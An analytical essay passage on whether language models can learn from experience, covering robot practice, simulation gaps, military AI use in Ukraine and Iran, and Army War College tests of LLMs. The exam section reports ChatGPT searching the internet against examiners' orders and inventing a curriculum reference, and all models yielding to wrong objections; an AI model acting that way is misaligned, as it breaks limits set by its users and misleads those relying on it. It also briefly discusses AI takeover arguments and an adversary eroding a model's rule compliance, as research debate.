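
The gain on the rings was small, but speed rose more, from 291 to 412 an hour. When Humanoid ran the robot's movements faster than in the demonstrations, the arm began to pull back before the gripper had closed. The developers therefore raised the speed in two steps and let the robot practise after each. In one illustrative run, the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 after the first increase and then recovered. The recordings could not have taught the robot this timing, because the people who made them never moved that fast.

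A robot that practised only with water bottles also handed over 40% more snack cans and 13% more soft bags per hour, so some of the learning carried over. But four days without a break amounts to 12,000 to 27,000 totes at the rates Humanoid measured before and after practice, and a person does not need thousands of attempts to learn to lift a box this reliably. LLM-based models can evidently improve through physical experience, so the strong reading of the argument is wrong for robots too, but they still learn the longer tasks less efficiently than people do.

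Humanoid expects its robots to reach its target success rate of 99.9% with more practice alone. Its simulated robots routinely reach 100%, and so far the real robots' results have followed the simulated curve. But Humanoid is forecasting the performance of its own product, and the last few failures may well come from things the simulation leaves out. Checking that the robots had met the target would take almost 11 hours of lifting totes at the fastest rate the company measured, because it would need about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

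### Practice in simulation

A simulated robot doesn't wear out, a program can reset it instantly, and developers can run thousands of copies at once. The difficulty is the simulation-to-reality gap, the drop in performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot.

Suppose the pond robot learns to brake in a simulator. A robot moving at speed v that locks its wheels slides a distance

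d = v² / (2 × μ × g)

where μ measures how well the wheels grip and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If the simulator sets μ at 0.1, a robot moving at one metre per second learns to brake about 0.5 metres before the red post. On real ice with μ at 0.05, it needs a full metre and slides half a metre too far.

Developers can narrow the gap by varying the simulated conditions, a method called domain randomisation. They might draw a new μ between 0.03 and 0.15 for every simulated crossing. If the network sees only the current picture, its best policy is to always brake 1.7 metres early, to allow for the slipperiest case. If it also receives its recent speeds, it can learn to brake lightly, measure how quickly it slows, and then choose its braking point. Slowing by half a metre per second every second, for example, implies a μ of about 0.05. The network's weights are fixed after training, but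 it adapts using what it has just observed, as an LLM does using its context window.

Varying the conditions in a simulator prepares a robot only for the variations somebody thought to include. If meltwater makes the robot's grip depend on speed, and the simulator doesn't model meltwater, no choice of the friction coefficient μ will prepare the robot for it.

Drone racing is the best-known success of this approach. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel described Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. Swift relied on its own camera, motion sensors and computer. A small network with no language component chose its commands. The network trained for 100 million simulated steps, which took less than an hour on one workstation.

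The researchers flew the real drone, recorded how its movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulated ones, and added a model of those differences to the simulator. They then continued training Swift in the corrected version. Eight of Swift's ten defeats came from collisions, and unlike a human pilot, it could not recover from a crash and fly on. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat former human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. It had a single forward-facing camera, and a network trained in simulation sent commands straight to its motors.

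These drones show that a machine can learn very fast physical skills with little real practice if its engineers can simulate the task well. Drone racing suits simulation because the course is fixed, air behaves much the same from day to day, and lap times clearly show who won. The drones did not use LLMs, so they are not evidence about what LLMs can do.

### Who repairs the simulator

In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with Khurram Javed, Sonya Huang cited self-driving companies, which train mostly in simulators, as an example of simulation's success. Javed replied that engineers must have gone through several rounds of building a simulator, finding too large a gap between it and the real world, and fixing it. The engineers received the real-world feedback, and the driving system had to wait for them to act on it. Javed asked whether the only problems worth solving are those for which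 someone can hire a large team to build a simulator first.

Swift supports Javed's claim that people do the repairs, because people noticed the drone's errors and chose how to model them. It gives less support to the worry about large teams, since a small research group did this with a little real flight data. But the group knew which errors to look for, and nobody would know that for a task that experts don't yet understand. Javed's example is a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does.

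Javed accepts practice in simulation, but he wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience, so that they can correct wrong predictions without waiting for an engineer. The walking robot of 2022 already did this. Its world model was a simulator built from its own movements. When the researchers began to knock it over with a pole, the falls entered its data and changed its predictions, so nobody had to program the pole into the simulator.

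A learned world model can also guide the training of other robot policies. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised a robot's average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 reached 61.4% on the same tasks.

Most world models stop changing once training ends, so Javed's problem returns. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU Center for Data Science, November 2026) presented one that corrects itself while it plans. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is built on JEPA, a design by team member Yann LeCun that predicts summaries of scenes. The system predicts which possible action sequence will end closest to a picture of the goal. It carries out the first few actions, compares the result with its prediction, adjusts a small part of its weights to reduce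 the error, and plans again.

The pond robot could do this with its stopping distance. Suppose it predicts

distance = k × speed

with k = 1, and at a speed of 1 it actually takes 2 metres to stop. If each correction removes half the error, k rises to 1.5 after the first stop and 1.75 after the second. The robot needs no reward and no engineer, because the world supplies the right answer each time it stops.

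In simulated tests, the corrections helped most when the model had little training data. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of pushing a single shape succeeded 28.1% of the time without corrections and 60.8% with them. Without corrections, a model trained on 16 times as many recordings succeeded only 43.5% of the time. Each correction took at most 0.03 seconds. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, corrections raised the success rate by 6 to 25 percentage points, depending on the planning method and which weights changed.

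The gains were much smaller in the tests closest to Javed's objection, where the researchers changed the physics. When they made the simulated object lighter, or made it lose speed faster, the fixed model succeeded in 76% to 82% of runs, and corrections added zero to six percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fixed model may already adapt using the last three frames it has seen. The system also discards its corrections after each run, so a robot using it would have to rediscover the state of the ice on every crossing.

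In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) kept the corrections from one run to the next and stored every observation for reuse. They tested eight changes in physics, including delayed motors and different contact between objects. Over 500 runs, the model's prediction error fell by 83% on average, and the best planning scores averaged 0.678, compared with 0.267 for the fixed model. The part of the system that judged progress on the task was trained before the physics changed and received no scores afterwards.

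Both studies answer part of Javed's objection, because in each an agent noticed and repaired errors in its own simulator. But neither used a language model, and in both the "real world" was another human-written simulator. The changed physics in the study by Zhang and colleagues also stayed the same for all 500 runs. At a minute per crossing, the pond robot would need more than eight hours to make 500 crossings, and the ice could change several times before it finished.

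## Why war is hard to learn in advance

The ice on the pond changes with the weather, regardless of what the robot does, but in war an enemy watches the robot and changes the conditions to make it fail. Applied to war, the fifth premise means that no army can learn enough beforehand from records, exercises and simulations, and has to learn the rest while it fights. This is an argument against LLMs only to the extent that people can avoid the same problem.

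### The argument from chess, simulation and data

In a 2023 essay for Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee argues against the idea that a superintelligent system could take over the world by out-thinking everyone, and he thinks chess has misled people about this. Both chess players see the whole board and every move has a known result, so a faster computer can look further ahead and play better. A commander has incomplete and partly false information, and more computing power does not supply the missing facts. Lee compares war to Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, which took experiments with 1,600 materials. Someone has to launch the campaign or build the prototype to learn what happens, and doing so is slow and requires other people's help. Lee adds that armies and arms companies know a great deal that they are unlikely to share.

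The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Lee was criticising, told Lee that a more intelligent designer would need fewer trials because it could choose designs that work under a wide range of conditions. Military planners can do this too, but they give up some performance in particular conditions. The pond robot that always brakes 1.7 metres early is safe on the slipperiest ice it trained for, but stops more than a metre short on the grippiest. An enemy can also create conditions outside the range that planners prepared for.

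The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Could GPT-5 revolutionize military strategy?* (2024), argued that nobody can simulate wars perfectly because they change with technology, politics, geography and thousands of other variables. His evidence about LLMs is out of date. He cited GPT-4, which played chess about as well as the top programs of 1976 and rock-paper-scissors like a small child, whereas the best models of late 2026 work out unfamiliar games by playing them. But his point about simulation does not depend on the model. Marcus grants that specialised AI has done well at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another, so machine learning can succeed against an opponent who adapts. But a program can practise Diplomacy any number of times under the same rules, whereas an enemy in war can introduce something that no practice game included.

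Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, give an economic version of the argument. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data, and judgement means deciding how much each outcome is worth. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, and someone rates getting wet at 10 units of annoyance and carrying an umbrella at 2. Their expected annoyance without the umbrella is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it is better to take it. If they rated getting wet at 5 instead, the same forecast would give an expected annoyance of 1.5, and it would be better to leave the umbrella at home.

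Machine learning makes prediction cheap. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes data and judgement more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Commercial AI succeeds where companies have plenty of relevant data and know what they want. Military tasks vary in both respects:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do better (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (errors in targeting) |
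| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

LLMs have since made sparse data less of an obstacle, because a model with broad general knowledge needs fewer examples of each new task. The need for judgement has changed less. A better model may weigh aims more skilfully, but governments and commanders still have to decide what a war is for.

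Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) checks war against eight conditions under which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell say machine learning works well. Some of these are outdated. For example, the task should not need long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge, which LLMs now handle routinely, or dexterity, which robots are acquiring. Lindsay finds that war meets one condition, tolerance for error, more easily than the rest, because commanders accept some mistakes as unavoidable. The conditions that are still hard to meet are plentiful examples, clear feedback and a task that changes slowly. Because these describe the task rather than the learner, their absence may also make war hard for human staffs to learn.

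### An enemy who adapts

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a military problem, a clever adversary will change the problem and "go beyond the training set."

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose to an enemy that has learned to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent picks each option at random a third of the time, every strategy wins, loses and draws equally often on average. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which relied on deceiving the Allies about the main direction of the attack. Had the Allies seen through this sooner, they might have encircled the German army. Even a superior planner could only have found the best gamble available.

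An adapting enemy therefore hinders every learner, but LLMs have an additional weakness because all copies of a model share the same blind spots. A ruse that fools one copy will probably fool the others until somebody intervenes, whereas one that fools a staff officer may not fool the next. In the experiment by Fallah and colleagues, an adapting attacker halved a fixed model's compliance with its rules. But a correction can reach every copy within hours, while an army has to retrain its officers in groups.

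### Results that come late or not at all

War colleges teach strategists to set clear goals and measure progress towards them, but Lindsay observes that in practice the goals are ambiguous and contested, and that armies fall back on measuring their own performance. An air force may count the bombs it dropped because it cannot tell what the bombing achieved. This is the same mistake as rewarding the pond robot for how fast its wheels turn.

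Feedback is much better at the lowest level of fighting. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026) that DELTA, the combat software Ukraine's forces use to combine video and reports from the front, records more than 6,600 hits on enemy targets a day. A system that learns to recognise vehicles can find out whether it was right thousands of times a day. Nobody can measure each day whether a campaign is bringing the war closer to an end.

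Missing feedback hinders generals as much as LLMs, since a general who wins cannot rerun the battle to see whether another plan would have won sooner. Delayed feedback hinders LLMs more. An officer who stays in post for a year may connect a failed attack in June with a decision made in March. An LLM whose context was cleared in between can do so only if the harness saved both the decision and the reasons for it.

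### Battles without a second try

Suppose a staff has a new plan that wins 60% of the time, while the usual plan wins 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 95% confidence level, the staff would need about

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

battles, all fought under similar conditions. Few armies fight that many in a war, and by the end the conditions would have changed.

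Some systems have to work the first time. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to Lindsay, Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it was used. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

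Human staffs have the same problem. Nobody has fought a full-scale nuclear war, and many officers retire without having fought a large conventional one. They learn about such wars from histories, doctrine and exercises, so a peacetime general, like an LLM, learns about war largely from records people made. People need less experience to learn than LLMs do, but an LLM has read about more wars than any officer has.

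The problem is also smaller later in a long war than in its first days, because a drone crew that flies every day gets many chances to try again.

### What armies keep secret

Secrecy is the one feature that hinders LLMs in particular. A staff officer with a security clearance can read classified reports and ask a colleague what happened last week, while a commercial LLM has learned mostly from public text. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) call the shortage of good data on warfighting "a fundamental limitation" and contrast it with programming, where training data is abundant online and answers are easy to check. Lee makes a broader point using the economist Friedrich Hayek's "man on the spot", who knows things about local circumstances that no central planner does.

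An army can remove much of this obstacle by giving a model access to its files, either in the context window or in training. This is difficult in a large bureaucracy, and Lindsay expects classification to make it harder for units to share data. But this is a limit on who may see the data, and better access would help human analysts too. It would not reveal the enemy's secrets to analysts or models.

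### When the organisation does the learning

The best reply to the argument is that an army can keep what it learns from experience even if no single copy of its models does. It can collect records of what happened, retrain its models, test the new versions and send them to the front. No copy has to change its own weights during a battle, as long as the next version arrives in time.

Robert Grossman, who directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency (NSA), describe a process in which an organisation gathers and cleans data, builds a model, puts it into a working system and measures the effects of the system's actions. They argue that a good-enough model in use is worth more than a better one still in the laboratory. Their example is a system that the NSA deployed in Iraq in 2007, which combined intercepted signals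 with satellite images and reports from raids. Processing the data in Iraq cut the time information took to reach soldiers from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

Goldfarb and Lindsay could accept most of this. They expect that people will have to decide which data to collect, notice when it no longer fits the situation, and constantly repair the systems that use it. In their account, the army as a whole learns, with machines as part of it, so they object to replacing staffs with AI but not to using it. Khurram Javed complained that when a simulator is wrong, engineers receive the real-world feedback instead of the AI, but for an army this matters only if the engineers respond too slowly.

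Organisations can also learn badly. Grossman and Goldman point out that in armed forces, the units that run the computers, build the models and use the models are often separate and have little contact with each other. Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler give a Russian example in *Speed and Risk* (2026). By 2023 the developer Aleksandr Barashkov had recognised that drones needed an encrypted radio link, and built one that later proved effective. By his own account, the army's procurement authorities at first derided it. The army kept using poorly configured civilian equipment, which the Ukrainians learned to disrupt.

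An enemy can also interfere with the learning by feeding the other side false data. The retrained model may then be worse than the old one, and the army would send it to every unit. Checking the data for tampering slows each update.

### How fast an update has to be

Suppose an enemy changes its countermeasures every six weeks, and that a system works well only when it has an update for the current ones. The share of the time for which it is current is

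1 − (weeks to update / weeks between enemy changes)

or zero if the update takes longer than the interval. An update that takes two weeks leaves the system current for four weeks out of six, or two-thirds of the time. An update that takes seven weeks arrives a week after the enemy has moved on, and so does every update after it. The system never catches up.

The two weeks might consist of three days to notice that something has changed, four to collect and label examples, two to train, three to test and two to distribute the result. If the army adds a two-week safety assessment, the update takes four weeks and the system is current only a third of the time. That would give commanders a strong reason to skip the assessment.

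The formula assumes that the enemy changes on a fixed schedule. If the enemy instead starts work on a new countermeasure only when an update defeats the old one, and needs six weeks to finish, the system is current for six weeks in every eight (75%) with the two-week update and six in every thirteen (46%) with the seven-week update. A system that is always late can also be useful if the enemy returns to old tactics and retraining has not made the system forget them.

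Grossman and Goldman note that training an LLM takes months, so an army could not train one from scratch for each change. Smaller updates to the weights take less time. When a lesson can be put into words, an LLM also has an advantage over an image recogniser, because an officer can describe a new countermeasure in a paragraph and put it in the model's context window the same day.

### What Ukraine's war has shown about speed

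Observers of the war in Ukraine give very different figures for the length of a cycle:

| Source | What it measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Research for the French institute Ifri | Phases in the development of drones | eight in four years, or one every six months |
| Schwennesen and colleagues | Time from battlefield feedback to improved design | six months on average |
| An RAF officer | Time between versions | eight weeks |
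| Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the US think tank CNA | New drones and defences against them | two weeks to three months |
| A Ukrainian drone manufacturer | Changes to its products | weekly |

The Ifri figure comes from *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026). The RAF officer's figure comes from a Breaking Defense report published earlier in the war, and Bendett's comes from CEPA, a policy institute. Schwennesen and colleagues report the manufacturer's claim, which it made while defending the industry against a German competitor's mockery. The figures probably vary largely because developing a new type of drone takes longer than changing its software. The invented six-week interval falls within their range.

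Grossman and Goldman describe how Ukraine used image-tracking software in 2024 to make Russian jamming of the radio link matter less. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage with drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. According to Euronews (2026), fibre-optic drones were a novelty in 2024, and by 2025 Russia was making at least 6,000 a month of a single model. Schwennesen and colleagues find that Russia innovates more slowly than Ukraine but can produce a proven design in far larger numbers. The Ifri researchers conclude from Ukraine's ground robots that innovation lies in the capacity to adapt and not in any one design.

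The same manufacturer says that European arms companies need three to five years to certify even minor upgrades. An enemy that changes every six weeks would change 26 times during a three-year certification.

### Sharing the data

Ukraine has also made battlefield data available for training AI, which is relevant to the argument from secrecy. In January 2026 the government and the American software company Palantir launched a secure platform with images of enemy drones (*Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*). On 12 March the defence minister said Ukraine would open its data to allies too (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to the platform, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

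A larger collection, Avengers Labs, holds five million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, and Ukraine keeps adding to it. Five million frames is less than two days of video at 30 frames a second, so people who can choose and label the right frames are probably scarcer than footage. The ministry says that a detection system trained on the collection processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, but does not say how often the system raises a false alarm.

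Governments can evidently negotiate access to secret combat data when both sides gain. Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs on 24 August, under a UK government *Joint declaration of intent* (2026) that is not legally binding and starts with pilot projects. A month later, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British defence companies could train models on the data, which never leaves Ukraine's protected system.

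Russia is doing something similar. In October its defence ministry announced a platform that gives developers of unmanned systems combat data for training AI, and said that more than 40 organisations had joined, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). The number may be too high, since Sputnik is a Russian state outlet. But if both armies shorten their cycles, neither necessarily gains, because how much of the time a system is up to date depends on how fast each side moves relative to the other.

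All this is good evidence that an army can use models whose weights stay fixed between updates to learn from fighting, but it is weaker evidence about LLMs. The Ifri researchers found that most AI at the front does narrow jobs such as recognising and tracking objects in video, while people keep control of lethal decisions. Language models play a smaller part in the cycle. Schwennesen and colleagues saw technicians use them, along with online communities, for help configuring equipment.

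The data also comes from a single war, just as the thousand robots' experience came from a single pond. The five million frames from Ukraine mostly show Russian equipment in Ukrainian terrain. A country preparing to fight a different enemy elsewhere can start from this data, but it would have to collect the rest after the fighting began.

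## What language models do in military use, and where the limit applies

Only some military work involves acting in unfamiliar surroundings while an enemy watches. Translating an intercepted message, working out how many lorries a brigade needs and flying a drone under fire differ in how much anyone has to learn on the spot. They also differ in whether the model, the people using it, or the organisation that maintains the system and its data can do the learning.

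News reports tend to call every such system AI. In *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, Seck (2026) reports that the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credited a machine-learning tool with saving many aircraft in Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The tool may not be an LLM, since machine learning also includes small networks that only find vehicles in video.

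### Reading reports and intelligence

Much military use of LLMs is ordinary office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to Nichols's *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026). Task & Purpose describes Army writers learning to use AI tools to draft doctrine, the published principles that guide how soldiers approach military problems. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists translating and sorting intercepted messages in several languages as uses.

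These tasks need hardly any learning from interaction. The material is already text, the model can read it in its context window, and a reader who knows the subject can catch many of the mistakes. Fixed weights cause trouble mainly when vocabulary or the enemy's habits change, and adding a glossary or a week of recent reports to the context window often provides the missing information.

The best-known military use of an LLM is as one part of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data in one display, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). It grew out of a 2017 project to sort drone video with image-recognition networks, and Anthropic's Claude became part of it only in late 2024, so some of Maven's gains are older than its LLM. *Fighting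 with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, cites a 2024 report that a corps headquarters using AI needed only 20 people for work that had taken far more in the Iraq war.

Accounts of what Claude did in the Iran campaign differ. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), reported that Claude was used for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulation. Klare writes that commanders can have the combined system list and rank targets of a given type. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude coordinates the components that merge data and assess damage and makes the whole system easier to use, but does not recommend targets itself. Those components are older than LLMs. The accounts could all be accurate if Claude turned officers'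 questions into queries that older software answered. Outsiders cannot check this because the details are not public, as The Soufan Center (2026) notes.

Olson reports that Anthropic had fallen out with the Trump administration and that, hours before the strikes began, the president told government agencies to stop using Claude. Klare writes that the company had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Central Command, which ran the campaign, still used Claude, at the start of what The Soufan Center describes as a six-month phase-out. In June the Pentagon's AI chief stated under oath that Maven was using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to SpaceWar's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. The statement supported xAI in a lawsuit over its power supply, so its praise of Grok's efficiency is weak evidence. If Claude had stored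 irreplaceable experience of the war in its weights, replacing it would have lost that experience. Whatever Maven had learned about Iran was in its databases and in the people who used it.

The system was fast. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report carried by The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), and Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days.

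On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab. Reports put the number killed at between 156 and 175, most of them children. The building was once part of a neighbouring military base. A fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, Defense One reports. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) summarises other news reports, which blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

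If the outdated record was the main cause, a model that learned continually could have made the same mistake, because it would have had no evidence that the building was now a school. Someone needed to check the building's current use. If each check took one person an hour, checking 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day, would require 43 people working eight-hour shifts. At ten hours per target, it would require about 430 people. An army can choose to assign enough people to check targets at that pace, whichever model it uses.

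An army also has to find out what its strikes achieved. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards, because an organisation that doesn't check cannot learn from its mistakes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in the same article that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

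Opponents can use commercial models too. According to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked actor had tried to use Claude against American naval forces. When both sides have similar models, an advantage has to come from having better information and correcting it sooner.

### Exams and wargames

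Planning staffs turn a commander's aim into coordinated orders. The US Army War College, which prepares officers for senior posts, has published several tests of LLMs on this kind of work.

*Can AI Pass the US Army War College* reports that three faculty panels gave the college's oral examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in February and March 2026. The examiners spoke to each model aloud, asked two or three questions from the official list of 12 and followed up with their own. They graded each model's use of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. The models received no course materials.

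All four models passed. On a scale where an A is 4.0 and a B+ about 3.3, Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok 3.38, and Gemini 3.28. Claude's lead was statistically significant, but the calculation treated the 13 to 16 grades per model as independent. Only eight examiners gave those grades, and each graded several categories. All eight knew they were examining AI.

The follow-up questions exposed weaknesses. Three of the models typically gave opening answers of 30 to 60 seconds, while a student might talk for four or five minutes. ChatGPT searched the internet even though the examiners had forbidden it, and it invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Every model got worse as the session went on. Gemini's voice also became garbled, so part of its decline may have come from the audio software.

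All four models also backed down when an examiner disagreed. A model should back down when the objection is correct, but one that also backs down when the objection is wrong is useless as a check on its commander. The grades do not distinguish between these cases. The exam mainly tests what officers know and can explain, which a model can learn from text, so passing it is little evidence of whether a model could learn from a campaign.

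A wargame comes closer, because the plan has consequences in the game. In late May 2025, the college used Donovan, a Scale AI system, in a week-long classified game. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan guessed instead of calculating when players asked how long a movement would take, and that it could not reason about geography. It also could not recall earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory for it, which limited what it could learn from those exchanges.

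The finding about memory fits the third premise, that LLMs do not keep what they learn from experience. But it reflects Donovan's harness as much as its model. A store of notes could have carried lessons from one session to the next, as it did in Tablan's bank study, and a routing program could have calculated the times. The Army's failure to learn was more serious. The wargamers knew what was wrong, but the programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not pay the vendor to fix it, and Donovan's performance did not improve.

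That July, when Donovan ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the college used it in two more exercises. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game on 18 July in which a team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because they were slow to change the plan.

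In the other exercise, on 1 July, student strategists drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposals left out Taiwan, and Donovan did not prompt them to consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI is by design incapable of abductive reasoning, which means inferring a plausible explanation or possibility without a precedent.

This evidence is too weak for such a strong conclusion. Wilcox and Metcalf call it anecdotal, the students missed Taiwan as well, and the model was more than a year old. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was forming and testing theories about games it had never seen. Pfaff, who works at the same college, considers AI-enabled systems particularly valuable for abduction. In his example, a model flags an odd pattern, soldiers propose explanations, and both look for evidence to tell the explanations apart.

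The behaviour of the team that stuck to its plan is likely to remain a problem as models improve, because it comes from the people using them. A better model will be right more often, which gives its users more reason to stop checking its answers.

No exam or wargame results for newer models appear to be public. The college recommends repeating the exam, and it planned a strategic wargame for spring 2026. Scale AI argues that tools like its own are mature enough for wide but limited use, but agrees that there is too little comparative evidence to guide doctrine and purchasing. Some people who tested such systems, writing for the Modern War Institute, reported success in wargaming but wanted LLMs combined with rule-based software before anyone relies on them with lives at stake.

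### When officers plan with a model

In classrooms, the officers did most of the learning. During the 2024–25 academic year, the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College held five planning exercises and gave a few students access to an LLM in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the tool as model-agnostic, meaning it did not depend on one particular LLM, and does not name the models behind it. The study relied on surveys and the vendor's record of how often students used the tool.

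Students used the tool most at the start, when they were analysing the mission and wanted many ideas, and less as they narrowed the options down. Those who kept using it reported better answers in the later steps, but people who had found it helpful were also more likely to continue. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use the tool when the exercise gave him a job outside artillery. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and often found the output redundant. They also tended to ask one another before asking the model.

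The study is better evidence of what help officers look for than of whether the model improved their plans, which it did not measure. The help they look for may change as models improve, since a student who expects an LLM to know less than an expert will consult it less. Chapa and Cantu recommend prepared prompts, training and fixed points at which a team must compare its work with the model's.

A wargame at the US Army Command and General Staff College in November 2025 used similar aids. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), instructors prepared tested prompts and answer templates, and students had two hours of training in skills such as telling the model which tables to use for a calculation and knowing when to overrule it. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) reports that AI increased the players' output, though this doesn't show that their decisions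 improved.

Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, describes real planning at US Forces Japan, where planners mostly used Claude Sonnet in Maven. The command has military, diplomatic and policy roles that do not fit under one heading. The model quickly drafted a series of tidy descriptions of the command, but each failed in a different place, usually by making one role subordinate to the others. The planners eventually recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own mission. Denzel found the drafts useful because they made it easy to see where each idea failed.

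A campaign plan has to put some aims ahead of others. Denzel thinks nobody can discover that order in the data, because a commander has to choose it and answer for it. This objection to relying on the model is not about learning. Denzel worries that polished, balanced plans make it easy for a staff to avoid choosing.

Pfaff contrasts planning with recognising objects. If a model labels a picture as showing a tank, an officer can check by looking at the picture. An officer can't check a plan this way in advance, so Pfaff proposes judging the whole system of people, data and models, partly by whether its decisions improve with feedback.

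### Logistics and cyber operations

Logistics has clearer feedback, because supplies arrive or they don't. Much of it is also exact arithmetic, which is why Donovan's guesses were a serious fault. Suppose a column of 60 lorries with 100 metres between them drives 180 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour. The column is 6 kilometres long, so the time until the last lorry arrives is

(180 + 6) / 30 = 6.2 hours

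An LLM that answers "about six hours" from similar examples sounds right but is off by 12 minutes. Ten such columns crossing the same bridge one after another need two hours, so a schedule that leaves out their length will fail. The LLM can avoid this error by passing the numbers to a program that does the calculation.

The lasting lessons in logistics are mostly numbers too, such as real speeds on a bad road or how often a lorry breaks down. An organisation can record them in a table that the planning software uses, without changing any LLM. There is little published evidence on LLMs in this work. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built a prototype in which several LLM agents help plan missions and generate flight paths. The U.S. Army's *Outpacing the Pacing Threat* is a plan for adopting AI across all the functions of a corps or division, not a test of it.

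Cyber operations depend much more on learning from interaction, and an LLM can do some of that learning. The work takes place inside computers, so a model can run a command, read the result within seconds and try something else, as it does when it repairs a program. It can also keep notes for the next session. But an attacker, unlike an ordinary programmer, faces a defender who wants the attempt to fail. A failed attempt may alert the defender, who then changes the system and makes the notes out of date. Defence is easier to practise, because defenders can test repairs on copies of their own systems as often as they like. Armed forces publish very little about how well LLMs attack or defend, so the best evidence is the models' strength in civilian software work.

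### Giving drones orders in words

Most military drones still need at least one trained operator each for all but the simplest tasks. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened a contest for an "orchestrator", software that would turn plain English into detailed commands for a whole group of vehicles, so that a person without special training could direct them (Breaking Defense, 2026). In DIU's announcement, a general involved in the project says commanders should be able to state the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities, instead of clicking through menus.

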